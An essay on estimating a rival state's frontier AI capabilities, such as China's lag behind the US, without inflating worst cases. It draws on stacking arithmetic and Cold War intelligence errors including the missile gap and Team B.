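# How governments can estimate a rival's frontier AI capabilities without inflating the worst case

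## What an estimate of a rival's AI claims, and how worst cases enter it

An intelligence estimate is a conclusion about a fact or future event that nobody can observe directly, given with its uncertainty. Governments routinely make such estimates of what rival states can do. For most of the twentieth century these concerned bombers, missiles and nuclear material. They now also concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given date, and the question is usually how far China is behind the United States.

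Public estimates of a rival's AI capabilities tend to give its lag in months. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a model called Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that the lead was gone. In late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the lag as "up to nine months". Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what each writer chose to count, so they don't by themselves show that China closed an eight-month gap by midsummer and reopened it by the end of autumn.

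### What "N months behind" asserts

A lag is the time between one country's model reaching a level of capability and the rival's model matching it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Only the backward-looking gap is a measurement, and most quoted figures refer to it.

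The choice of test matters as much. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 found Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind. On an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which infers one underlying ability from many tests and allows for the difficulty of each, the same model was a little over five months behind. On the fitted trend, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a lag of eleven months. All three figures come from one article. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead reported a gap in performance, of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting that into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising on that particular test.

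Even with the test and the direction settled, "China is N months behind" can refer to four things, and they need not move together.

Claims about a rival's best released model are the easiest to check, because outsiders can run the model. CAISI's eight-month estimate was this kind of claim. It described one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in five fields from cybersecurity to abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the model did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own technical report suggested.

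The best unreleased model is harder to assess. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it, so any lag measured against that model changes by six weeks depending on which date the analyst uses. American officials can also learn something about what American companies hold back, but much less about what Moonshot holds back. Comparing unreleased American models with released Chinese ones will therefore overstate the American lead, while comparing only released models will miss whatever either side is holding back.

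An estimate can also cover a rival's capacity to build its next model. This depends heavily on compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, but also on researchers, money and data. The security company Recorded Future assesses these factors separately, and finds that China has an improving talent pool and widely adopted open models but far less private investment than America. The lag in released models can shrink even while capacity stays weak, for example through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of doing this on an industrial scale. A lab that relies on distillation could follow closely for years without being able to lead.

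The last part of an estimate covers how the economy and the armed forces use AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee in written testimony that China's top models trail by "several months or more". Chan also said that Chinese policymakers want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. The military and security agencies want it for attack and defence. A country whose models trail could still lead in using them, and for some military purposes an older model in wide use may matter more than a newer one in a laboratory. Compute matters here too, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once and how fast they work.

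### Likelihood, confidence and the planning case

Likelihood is how probable an analyst judges something to be. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, ties likelihood terms to percentages, so "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Confidence is a judgment about the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate, usually rated low, moderate or high. An analyst might think it 70 percent likely that the best Chinese model is at least four months behind, but hold that view with low confidence because it rests on one company's published scores. Low confidence means that the next piece of evidence could change the 70 percent estimate substantially, not that the probability is low.

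Calibration is how closely an analyst's stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of a hundred statements a 70 percent probability, about seventy should be true. A single estimate isn't enough to judge an analyst's calibration, which is a reason to track accuracy over many estimates.

A planning case is a bad but possible case that policymakers choose to insure against, as a homeowner buys fire insurance without predicting a fire. It is labelled with its own probability and kept apart from the estimate. ODNI's directive leaves room for planning cases, since it tells analysts to assess alternatives, particularly when improbable events could have large effects. Worst-case inflation occurs when the label is lost and readers mistake a case that was included because it would be terrible for the one analysts expect.

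Regulators of toxic chemicals were building worst cases into their estimates decades ago. In *Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser objected that the Environmental Protection Agency's new cancer guidelines openly sought a "plausible upper bound" instead of a best estimate. If one set of assumptions implied 1 cancer per 100,000 people and another implied 1 per 10,000, they wrote, most agencies would use the second even if it were much less likely to be accurate. An official who receives only the upper bound cannot recover the best estimate or tell how much caution the figure already includes.

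### Stacking

Caution is hardest to notice when an analyst adds a little at every step. Suppose an analyst estimates the effective computing power behind a rival's next model by multiplying four uncertain quantities: how many chips the lab has, how fast each chip is, how much of the time the chips spend on training, and how much the lab's algorithms get out of each unit of work. To be prudent, the analyst sets each quantity at its 90th percentile, a value with only a one-in-ten chance of being too low. The product then has far less than a one-in-ten chance of being too low.

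The calculation is easiest if each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that people know only to within a multiple ("half as many, or twice as many"). Multiplying the factors is the same as adding their logarithms. Suppose each of the four logarithms has a standard deviation of σ. Each 90th percentile is then 1.282σ above the median, so the four together are 4 × 1.282σ = 5.13σ above the median of the sum. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √4 × σ = 2σ. Multiplying the four 90th-percentile values therefore gives an estimate 5.13 / 2 = 2.56 standard deviations above the median. That is about the 99.5th percentile, so the chance that the true value is higher is roughly one in 200.

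The table adds a concrete scale, by assuming that each factor's 90th percentile is double its median.

| Factors, each at its 90th percentile | Stacked product, as a multiple of the median | Where it really lies | Chance that the truth is higher | True 90th percentile of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90th percentile | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 96.5th | 1 in 29 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 98.7th | 1 in 76 | 3.3 |
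| 4 | 16 | 99.5th | 1 in 193 | 4 |

With four factors, the analyst makes four choices that don't look alarmist, yet reports a "one-in-ten case" of sixteen times the median when the correct figure is four times the median.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, worked out this effect, also called "creeping safety", for products of lognormal inputs. The calculation above assumes that the factors are independent and equally uncertain. If they tend to be high together, as when one smuggling network supplies both more chips and better ones, the errors cancel less and the stacked figure is less extreme. With a correlation of one half between the logarithms of every pair of factors, the stacked figure falls to about the 95th percentile. If one factor accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, stacking changes little. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic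 Risk Assessment*, examined five published simulations as well as simple products, and found that compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

Analysts can avoid stacking worst cases by carrying each factor's whole range through the multiplication, usually by having a computer draw random values thousands of times, and choosing a cautious percentile only once, from the final result. Stacking low values causes the opposite error, an underestimate. If four factors are each set at their 10th percentile, the estimate is one-sixteenth of the median, and there is only about one chance in 200 that the true value is lower.

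### Other ways to get a rival too strong

An honest range can still mislead if readers remember only one end of it. For *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*, Viscusi (1997) surveyed people about environmental risks and gave them conflicting assessments. They put "inordinate weight on the high risk assessment", whether it came from government or industry. If officials do the same, and there is no obvious reason to think they wouldn't, many who read that China is two to nine months behind will think mainly of two months, the more alarming figure. Ahmed's "up to nine months" instead gives only the reassuring end of the range.

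Missing evidence can also push an estimate up. Analysts may find little trace of a capability because the rival has hidden it well or because it doesn't exist. *Case Study: Iraq*, by the presidential commission that examined the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, found that analysts had in effect required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some then read contrary reports as further signs of concealment, so no observation could have lowered the estimate. An analyst would make the same mistake by taking a mediocre Chinese release as proof that a better model is being kept secret. That may be true in a given case, but the analyst should be able to name evidence that would count against it.

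Some of the people who supply estimates benefit when the threat looks large. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the American government ever ran its own project to build human-level AI, the office tracking foreign progress should be strictly separate from the builders, who could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Anthropic, which sells AI models, argues in a policy paper on the AI competition in 2028 for tighter limits on China's access to chips and for disrupting distillation of American models. It would benefit from both. Its argument may still be right, and the paper is more careful than most about separating model intelligence, adoption and global distribution, but officials should look for evidence the company did not supply. Rivals may also exaggerate their own progress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'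 *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings for the point that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and so lure others into chasing abilities that may be unachievable.

### Ways to get a rival too weak

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that the other side wants what we want and works the way we work. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, advised analysts in *Improving Intelligence Analysis* to write down their assumptions about another country's interests and habits, and to ask whether different assumptions would change the conclusion. Chan's testimony shows how mirror-imaging can mislead. An American who assumes that China is racing to general intelligence may see a shortage of giant training runs as failure, and overlook that China is putting smaller models into its factories and armed forces.

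Governments can also underestimate a rival by trusting a barrier. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (23 June 2026), the chief executive of a security company said China lacked the "bleeding-edge chips" and the data to develop a competitive frontier model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 twenty-three days later. K3 was still five months behind on scaling01's broader measure, so the executive was not entirely wrong, but smuggled chips and distilled outputs are ways around both shortages. The Bulletin's 2022 article reassured readers partly by pointing to American and allied dominance in semiconductors and AI talent. Secrecy is a similar barrier, and it did not keep the Manhattan Project's results from Soviet spies.

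Analysts also go wrong by assuming that a rival's slow progress will continue. In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been far closer than almost anyone expected. Forecasts from AI trend lines depend on which measure the analyst plots, though they look more rigorous. When scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, it projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index it projected that they would never catch up.

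### What the errors cost

Overestimates can start races. The scientists who pressed for the American atomic bomb feared a German one, but by June 1942 Hitler had decided against a crash programme. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American output in 1944 and, according to the Bulletin article, brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, including Soviet ones. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that AI developers who wrongly believe a rival is close behind may likewise accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. The Bulletin article adds that the scientists were right to push in 1942, given how little they knew. Preparing for a German bomb was defensible even though none was coming, and the same reasoning justifies having planning cases.

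Underestimating a rival's capabilities leaves defenders with less time than they expected. Moonshot planned to release K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If officials expect such a model to be eight months behind the frontier but it is two months behind, hospitals and power companies have two months instead of eight to fix the software flaws that the newest American models can find.

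American agencies have both underestimated and overestimated rivals, sometimes the same country within a few years. They did not expect the Soviet atomic bomb as early as 1949, and by the late 1950s Washington was alarmed by a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. In 1976 an outside panel called Team B pushed the estimate of Soviet power up again. The agencies missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, then wrongly reported in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The 2002 error led them to write the standards that their analysts now use to judge China's AI.

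## Soviet bombs and missiles, 1949 to 1969: too low, too high, too low again

American agencies spent more than forty years estimating what the Soviet Union could do. The government has since declassified many of those estimates, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what the Soviets built. The agencies underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb, then feared a missile lead that did not exist, and in the 1960s forecast too few missiles. Most of the forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), formal joint judgments in which any agency can record its dissent. Historians and officials have often repeated the numbers without the verbs that show how firm each forecast was, so the original wording is worth checking.

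### The bomb, 1946 to 1949

In October 1946 CIA analysts forecast that the Soviets would be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), describes how the forecast then moved later. By July 1948 the analysts had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

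On 9 September 1949, the CIA's director told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific and gave an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause, according to *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2019). Yet a CIA paper from 20 September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test to the public, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb (Burr, 2019).

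The forecast relied mainly on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The Americans and British had taken control of the rich sources elsewhere, and Western governments restricted exports of processing equipment. Analysts concluded that the Soviets had too little uranium for a large programme. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

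The analysts had evidence that their estimate was too low. Informants at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported in early 1947 that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no plausible use except turning uranium ore into metal, and 30 tons a month was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium implied two reactors for making plutonium. They set this aside because a project of that size would need more uranium than they thought the Soviets had, even though the calcium was itself a sign that their uranium figure was wrong.

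For their worst case, the analysts behind the same June 1947 report assumed that the Soviets had at best just reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942, when their first small reactor ran, and would advance from there at the American pace. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the absolute lower limit for a Soviet one. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, about five months earlier than the worst case allowed, and the Soviets tested a bomb 32 months later. The assumed pace was almost exactly right, but the assumed starting point was too late. A worst case gives little protection if it shares the main estimate's mistaken assumptions.

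The analysts also underestimated how much the Soviets gained from being second. The Soviets knew that a bomb would work, and they had the official American history of the project, published in 1945, as well as spies inside the Manhattan Project and help from German scientists. In July 1950, months after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying, CIA analysts still held that the spying had brought the Soviets no benefit. In a joint estimate of July 1949, published by the National Security Archive, analysts cited evidence of a finished plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium. They suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

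Soviet secrecy left gaps in the evidence, but the larger fault was an assumption about Soviet uranium that looked like a measurement. After the 1949 test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that the uranium estimates had rested entirely on "geologic reasoning". Institutional interest seems to have mattered little, since nobody gained from predicting a late date for the first Soviet bomb. Neglect mattered more, as none of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's analysis office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to Soviet atomic energy.

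Within a year, the estimates were too high. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviets had 25 bombs they could use against the United States. They had no stockpile of ready weapons that year, according to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

### The bomber gap

At the 1955 Aviation Day display in Moscow, the Soviets flew ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand and then apparently flew the same ten past again in a different formation. Western observers counted at least twenty. That count implied a force of up to forty, allowing for aircraft under repair. The ten were probably the only Bisons in existence at the time, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history and collection of estimates from the period.

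American forecasts of Soviet heavy bomber numbers rose quickly. According to Garthoff, projections made between 1955 and 1957 were for 700 to 800 bombers, but the Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. The Air Force supplied the projections, and the CIA at first accepted them. By 1958 CIA analysts had lowered them, using photographs from U-2 spy planes and a detailed study of Soviet aircraft factories.

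The agencies had been fairly candid about the weakness of their evidence. They explained in the foreword to a March 1956 estimate that they were relying partly on judgments of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They described the forces in the estimate as ones that the Soviets "could acquire" and were, they believed, "likely to acquire", but added that they could not say so with confidence. They also noted that the Soviets might turn to missiles instead, which is what happened. But because they put "could" and "likely" in the same sentence, a hurried official could read the estimate either as what the Soviets were able to build or as what they would probably build.

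Meanwhile the agencies underestimated shorter-range aircraft. They expected Soviet medium jet bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice that many. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging, in which the agencies assumed that Soviet planners, like American ones, cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean. The Soviets gave more weight to weapons that could reach the American and allied bases near their territory.

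When the predicted heavy bombers did not appear, the analysts presumed that the Soviets had cut bombers in favour of missiles. They could have concluded instead that the Soviets were less interested in intercontinental attack than they had assumed. In a 1968 review, preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, listed this inference among the causes of the next error, the overestimate of Soviet missiles. The inference was partly true, since the Soviets were concentrating on missiles, but the analysts had carried over their belief in a rapid build-up from bombers to missiles without testing it.

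### "Could" and "will" in December 1957

The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The American agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBM force in 1960 or 1961, but they now expected it between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The original forecast was much more accurate.

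The estimate that did most to create the missile gap is the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), approved that December. Its best-known figure is 500 Soviet ICBMs, and the text shows how a possibility turned into an expectation. Three statements stand within a few pages of each other:

- The Soviet Union "will seek to acquire a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible."
- A "substantial" capability means 500 missiles. A footnote calls this definition arbitrary.
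- The Soviets "could probably" have 500 missiles two or at most three years after their first ten.

A reader who combines the three will conclude that the Soviets would have 500 missiles by about 1961, although the agencies did not write that. In the discussion, twenty pages later, they explained that they had chosen the 500-missile programme "arbitrarily" to see whether the Soviet economy could afford it, and that they had no evidence that the Soviets planned to carry it out. But they also circulated the problem and conclusions separately, without the discussion, so officials who received only the short version saw the 500 figure and the footnote but not the statement that there was no evidence of such a plan.

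Even specialists can leave out that these estimates described what the Soviets could do. Garthoff, who had worked on CIA estimates, writes that the agencies "estimated 100 ICBMs deployed by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961". The original dates work out to between mid-1959 and mid-1960 for the first 100 and between mid-1960 and mid-1962 for the 500.

Stoertz thought the estimates had contributed to the missile gap but not caused it. He attributed the public alarm largely to people who compared the most the Soviets might do with what the Americans had planned. This is as lopsided as comparing unreleased American AI models with released Chinese ones.

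### The estimates of 1960 and their dissents

By February 1960 the agencies were estimating what the Soviets were likely to do, rather than what they could do. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), as published by the State Department, forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, 250 to 350 a year later and 350 to 450 in mid-1963. The agencies considered a crash programme that would produce 400 to 500 by mid-1961, but found no sign of one and rejected it. All of them thought more than 200 by mid-1961 was unlikely.

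The agencies' expected case was at least 35 times too high, even though they had separated it from the extreme case, which looks like good practice. The Soviets had four operational ICBM launchers in 1961.

One reason was that, with little evidence of missiles in the field, the analysts calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and other targets, and used the answer to judge what the Soviets were aiming for. Another reason was anchoring. Stoertz says that after 1957 the estimators backed away from their early dates but meant to adjust gradually, which makes sense when the starting point was an estimate, but this one was partly an arbitrary number.

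The armed services disagreed, roughly in line with their interests. The Army and Navy expected about 140 missiles in mid-1961, the bottom of the range. The Air Force expected 185, rising to 880 by mid-1964, because it believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority. By August 1960, the forecasts for mid-1963 were 200 launchers from the Army and Navy, 400 from the CIA's director and 700 from the Air Force, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The Air Force operated America's bombers and long-range missiles and stood to gain most from a Soviet lead in them, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. These interests may explain why the forecasts differed, but not why all of them were too high. The Army and Navy had by then cut their figure for mid-1961 to 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities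 for Long Range Attack* (1961), and even that was about twelve times the real number.

In the same August estimate, the agencies admitted that they could not identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, or any troops training to use ICBMs. They decided that the direct evidence was insufficient and relied instead on general arguments about Soviet strategy. In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief correctly objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that discarding it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". In another footnote he separated his estimate from his advice to planners. He judged that at the start of 1960 the Soviets could have launched only a few missiles in an emergency, probably from test facilities, but that planners would be prudent to assume that a first operational force existed.

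Other analysts had some reason to discount the lack of evidence, because American collection could not cover the vast areas where missiles might be and Soviet security was very tight. But they also used the lack of evidence to support high estimates. For instance, when Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, CIA, Army and Navy analysts suspected technical problems. Air Force analysts took the pause as a sign that the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it.

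Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, explained in a draft briefing of February 1961 why the agencies gave numbers anyway. The evidence on production and deployment was so poor that they would have preferred "to pass over it completely", but the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer. Because the weapon was so dangerous, officials got a precise-looking forecast where the evidence was thinnest.

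### What the photographs changed

Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes Corona and the U-2 as the breakthroughs that resolved the missile gap, while Garthoff gives most of the credit to satellite photographs taken during 1961. Forecasts of Soviet launchers fell quickly that year. By May the CIA thought 50 to 100 launchers more likely than the 150 it had forecast. A few months later, officials called the new estimate "probably too high" in a memorandum from the State Department archives.

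On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued the estimate that ended the dispute, now available from the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. The low figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and one other complex, perhaps Plesetsk, and the high figure allowed for complexes they had not yet found. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963.

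Photographs could settle the matter because analysts now knew what to look for and how much of the country they had seen. Launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, and the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They found nothing at many suspected locations and discovered two complexes in unexpected places.

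A rough calculation shows how much difference this made. It assumes that every complex had eight launchers, the number the agencies expected at the complexes then under construction, and that the photographs covered a random half of the possible sites. The 140 launchers at the bottom of the old forecast would have filled at least 17 complexes, and the chance of finding no more than one of them was about one in 7,000. The Air Force still dissented in September 1961, estimating about 50 launchers. Those would have filled about six complexes, and the chance of finding no more than one was about one in nine. The photographs had therefore nearly ruled out the old forecast, while the Air Force's new estimate was unlikely but still plausible. Before 1961, when far less of the country had been photographed, finding nothing was much weaker evidence.

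Later retellings make the 1961 estimate look more accurate than it was. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that warns against AI arms races repeats Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that the estimate counted "exactly four ICBMs". The agencies actually gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, and only later settled on four, the true figure for that year.

The missile gap came from both missing data and assumptions about what the Soviets wanted. Institutional interests widened the disagreement. The Soviets deliberately added to the confusion. In September 1961, the agencies noted that the Soviets had worked hard to create an image of great ICBM strength through propaganda.

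### Too few missiles in the 1960s

Satellites now let American agencies count Soviet launchers with some accuracy, but the agencies were much worse at forecasting how many the Soviets would build. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, they underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, although the error was a smaller share of a much larger force. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for several years ahead.

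Satellite photographs of silos under construction can show what force a country will have in a year or two, but they cannot show decisions that its leaders have not yet made. The agencies recognised this limit in September 1961, when they declined to give any number beyond mid-1963. In March 1963 they reported that their evidence did not indicate that the Soviets were trying "to outstrip or even match" American numbers of intercontinental weapons (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). That may well have been true at the time. The next year Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power, and the new leaders proved willing to make sacrifices that the estimators had not expected. The American ICBM force levelled off at 1,054 launchers in 1967. By October 1972 the Soviets had 1,527, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972).

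The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these underestimates famous in a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*. He compared American defence secretaries' annual forecasts with what the Soviets later deployed, and found that the forecasts had mostly been too low. He was arguing against a popular theory of the arms race, in which Americans routinely exaggerate the Soviet threat, build too much in response, and so provoke the Soviets into building more. If the forecasts had been too low for a decade, American exaggeration could not have been driving the build-up in those years. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, reports Wohlstetter's view that "arms race" is a term that "misleads as much as it informs", but thinks it reasonable that most people believed in a race.

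Michael Nacht replied in the same journal in 1975 and disputed how much Wohlstetter's comparison could prove. The result depends heavily on the starting year, and also on the weapon chosen. A series that begins in the early 1960s leaves out the bomber and missile gaps, while one that begins in 1955 would show that the agencies erred in both directions. In the same March 1963 estimate that played down Soviet missile numbers, the agencies thought that anti-missile defences might become the largest new Soviet military programme of the period. The Soviets deployed only a small system around Moscow. Wohlstetter was right that the American agencies did not always exaggerate, but his evidence does not show that they habitually underestimated the Soviets.

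Missiles that could reach Europe but not America are a clearer case of repeated underestimation. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers for these missiles. The agencies raised their estimate in 1961 and 1962, but got it right only in March 1963, when the Soviets had already finished about 600 launchers.

### The forecasts beside the outcomes

The table compares the main projections with what the Soviets built. Most of the outcomes come from Garthoff, but the October 1963 count comes from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

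| Date of estimate | Subject | Projection | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1948 to September 1949 | First atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too late |
| 1955 to 1957 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| December 1957 | ICBMs | "Could" reach 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 4 launchers in 1961 | Not a forecast, but widely read as one |
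| February 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 | Too high |
| February 1960 | Medium-range missile launchers, from mid-1961 | 250 | 709 by 1964 | Too low |
| August 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 200, 400 or 700, depending on the agency | 105–120 in October 1963 | Too high |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 75–125 | 105–120 in October 1963 | About right |
| September 1961 | Medium- and intermediate-range launchers, 1962–63 and after | 350–450 | 709 by 1964 | Too low |
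| July 1962 | The same, by 1965 | 550–650 | 709 by 1964 | Too low |
| March 1963 | Soviet aims in intercontinental weapons | No evidence of trying to match America | 1,527 ICBM launchers in 1972, against 1,054 American | Too low |
| October 1963 | ICBM launchers, mid-1965 | 250–350 | 209 | Too high |

Overcorrection may explain why estimates went from too low to too high after the 1949 test, although the Korean War began in the same period and also caused alarm. It explains the later errors less well. If the missile gap error had made analysts overcorrect, their next ICBM forecasts should have been too low, but the September 1961 forecast was about right and the October 1963 forecast was somewhat too high. The agencies also underestimated medium-range missiles both before and after they learned there was no missile gap, so overcorrection cannot be the cause there.

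A more consistent explanation is that analysts kept assuming Soviet leaders saw their needs much as Americans would. This led them to overestimate intercontinental weapons and underestimate regional ones at the same time. Satellites corrected their counts of existing weapons, but not their beliefs about what Soviet leaders would want five years later.

The forecasts may also have changed what the Soviets built. Garthoff points out that the estimators almost never allowed for this. They treated Soviet plans as fixed and hidden, when American programmes, some of them prompted by the estimates, could influence them. After Sputnik the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and by the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 the Soviets were far behind. This may well have helped persuade them to build the large force that the agencies then failed to predict, although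 other motives, such as the new leaders' ties to the armed forces, could have led to the same result.

Garthoff also explains why analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case whenever they were unsure. They believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. By the mid-1970s critics were arguing that CIA analysts now underestimated the Soviet threat, and in 1976 the agency's director let the Team B panel write a competing estimate.

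## Team B, 1976: an outside panel that raised the estimate

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, gave teams of outside experts access to secret intelligence so they could challenge the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The best known is Team B. The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens. Its members knew the estimates had been too low for much of the 1960s and believed the current ones still understated Soviet progress.

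The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes how the panel came about. In August 1975 the board's chairman, retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis". With the backing of all the intelligence chiefs, William Colby, Bush's predecessor, suggested that the board examine the next estimate first. Three members, including the physicist Edward Teller, did so and found weaknesses. In April 1976 the board asked again for a competitive analysis, and Bush agreed.

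Board members took an active part in choosing the three outside teams. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, one assessed the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another how well Soviet air defences would work against American bombers, and the third Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third team, and "Team B" usually means this group alone.

### A panel chosen for its outlook

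Team B's report, which the CIA released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), described the team's members as "deliberately selected" from experts who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. Capable advocates can nearly always make a good case, so doing so is only weak evidence that the case is true.

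A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the estimate is too low. A panel of pessimists would call it too low 95 percent of the time if it were, and 85 percent of the time if it were not. If that panel reports that the estimate is too low, the official should raise the probability only to 53 percent. The same report from a mixed panel, which would call the estimate too low 80 percent of the time if it were and 30 percent of the time if it were not, should raise the probability to 73 percent.

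This concerns only the panel's verdict. A one-sided panel can still find evidence or faulty reasoning that the agencies missed, and officials can check those for themselves. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B on these grounds in separate views attached to the Senate report. He thought competitive analysis should sharpen the issues, and that a panel of people who had doubted the missile gap would have been just as reasonable in 1962.

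The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two technical teams had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts and contributed constructively, but that the team on Soviet aims did not. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate that team's prestigious members, and the committee judged that the team's composition had predetermined the outcome.

### What Team B claimed about hardware

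Team B also made claims about particular weapons, and these can be checked against later evidence. Garthoff reviewed each claim and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. He was not a neutral judge, having helped negotiate arms limits with the Soviets, but most of the errors are easy to verify. The table compares four of the claims with later evidence from Garthoff and a 1981 CIA paper.

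| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, with a role in attacking America | 235 by 1984, based and trained for targets in Europe and Asia |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviets could quickly turn medium-range SS-20s into intercontinental missiles | They converted none |
| Air and missile defence | Anti-aircraft missiles and mobile radars could together give a significant defence against ballistic missiles | No mobile missile defence appeared; in 1981 the CIA thought air defences were weak against low-flying aircraft |
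| Civil defence | No reason to doubt that the Soviets could hold casualties to an acceptable level | CIA studies put immediate deaths at 15 million after a full evacuation, and 85 million with little preparation |

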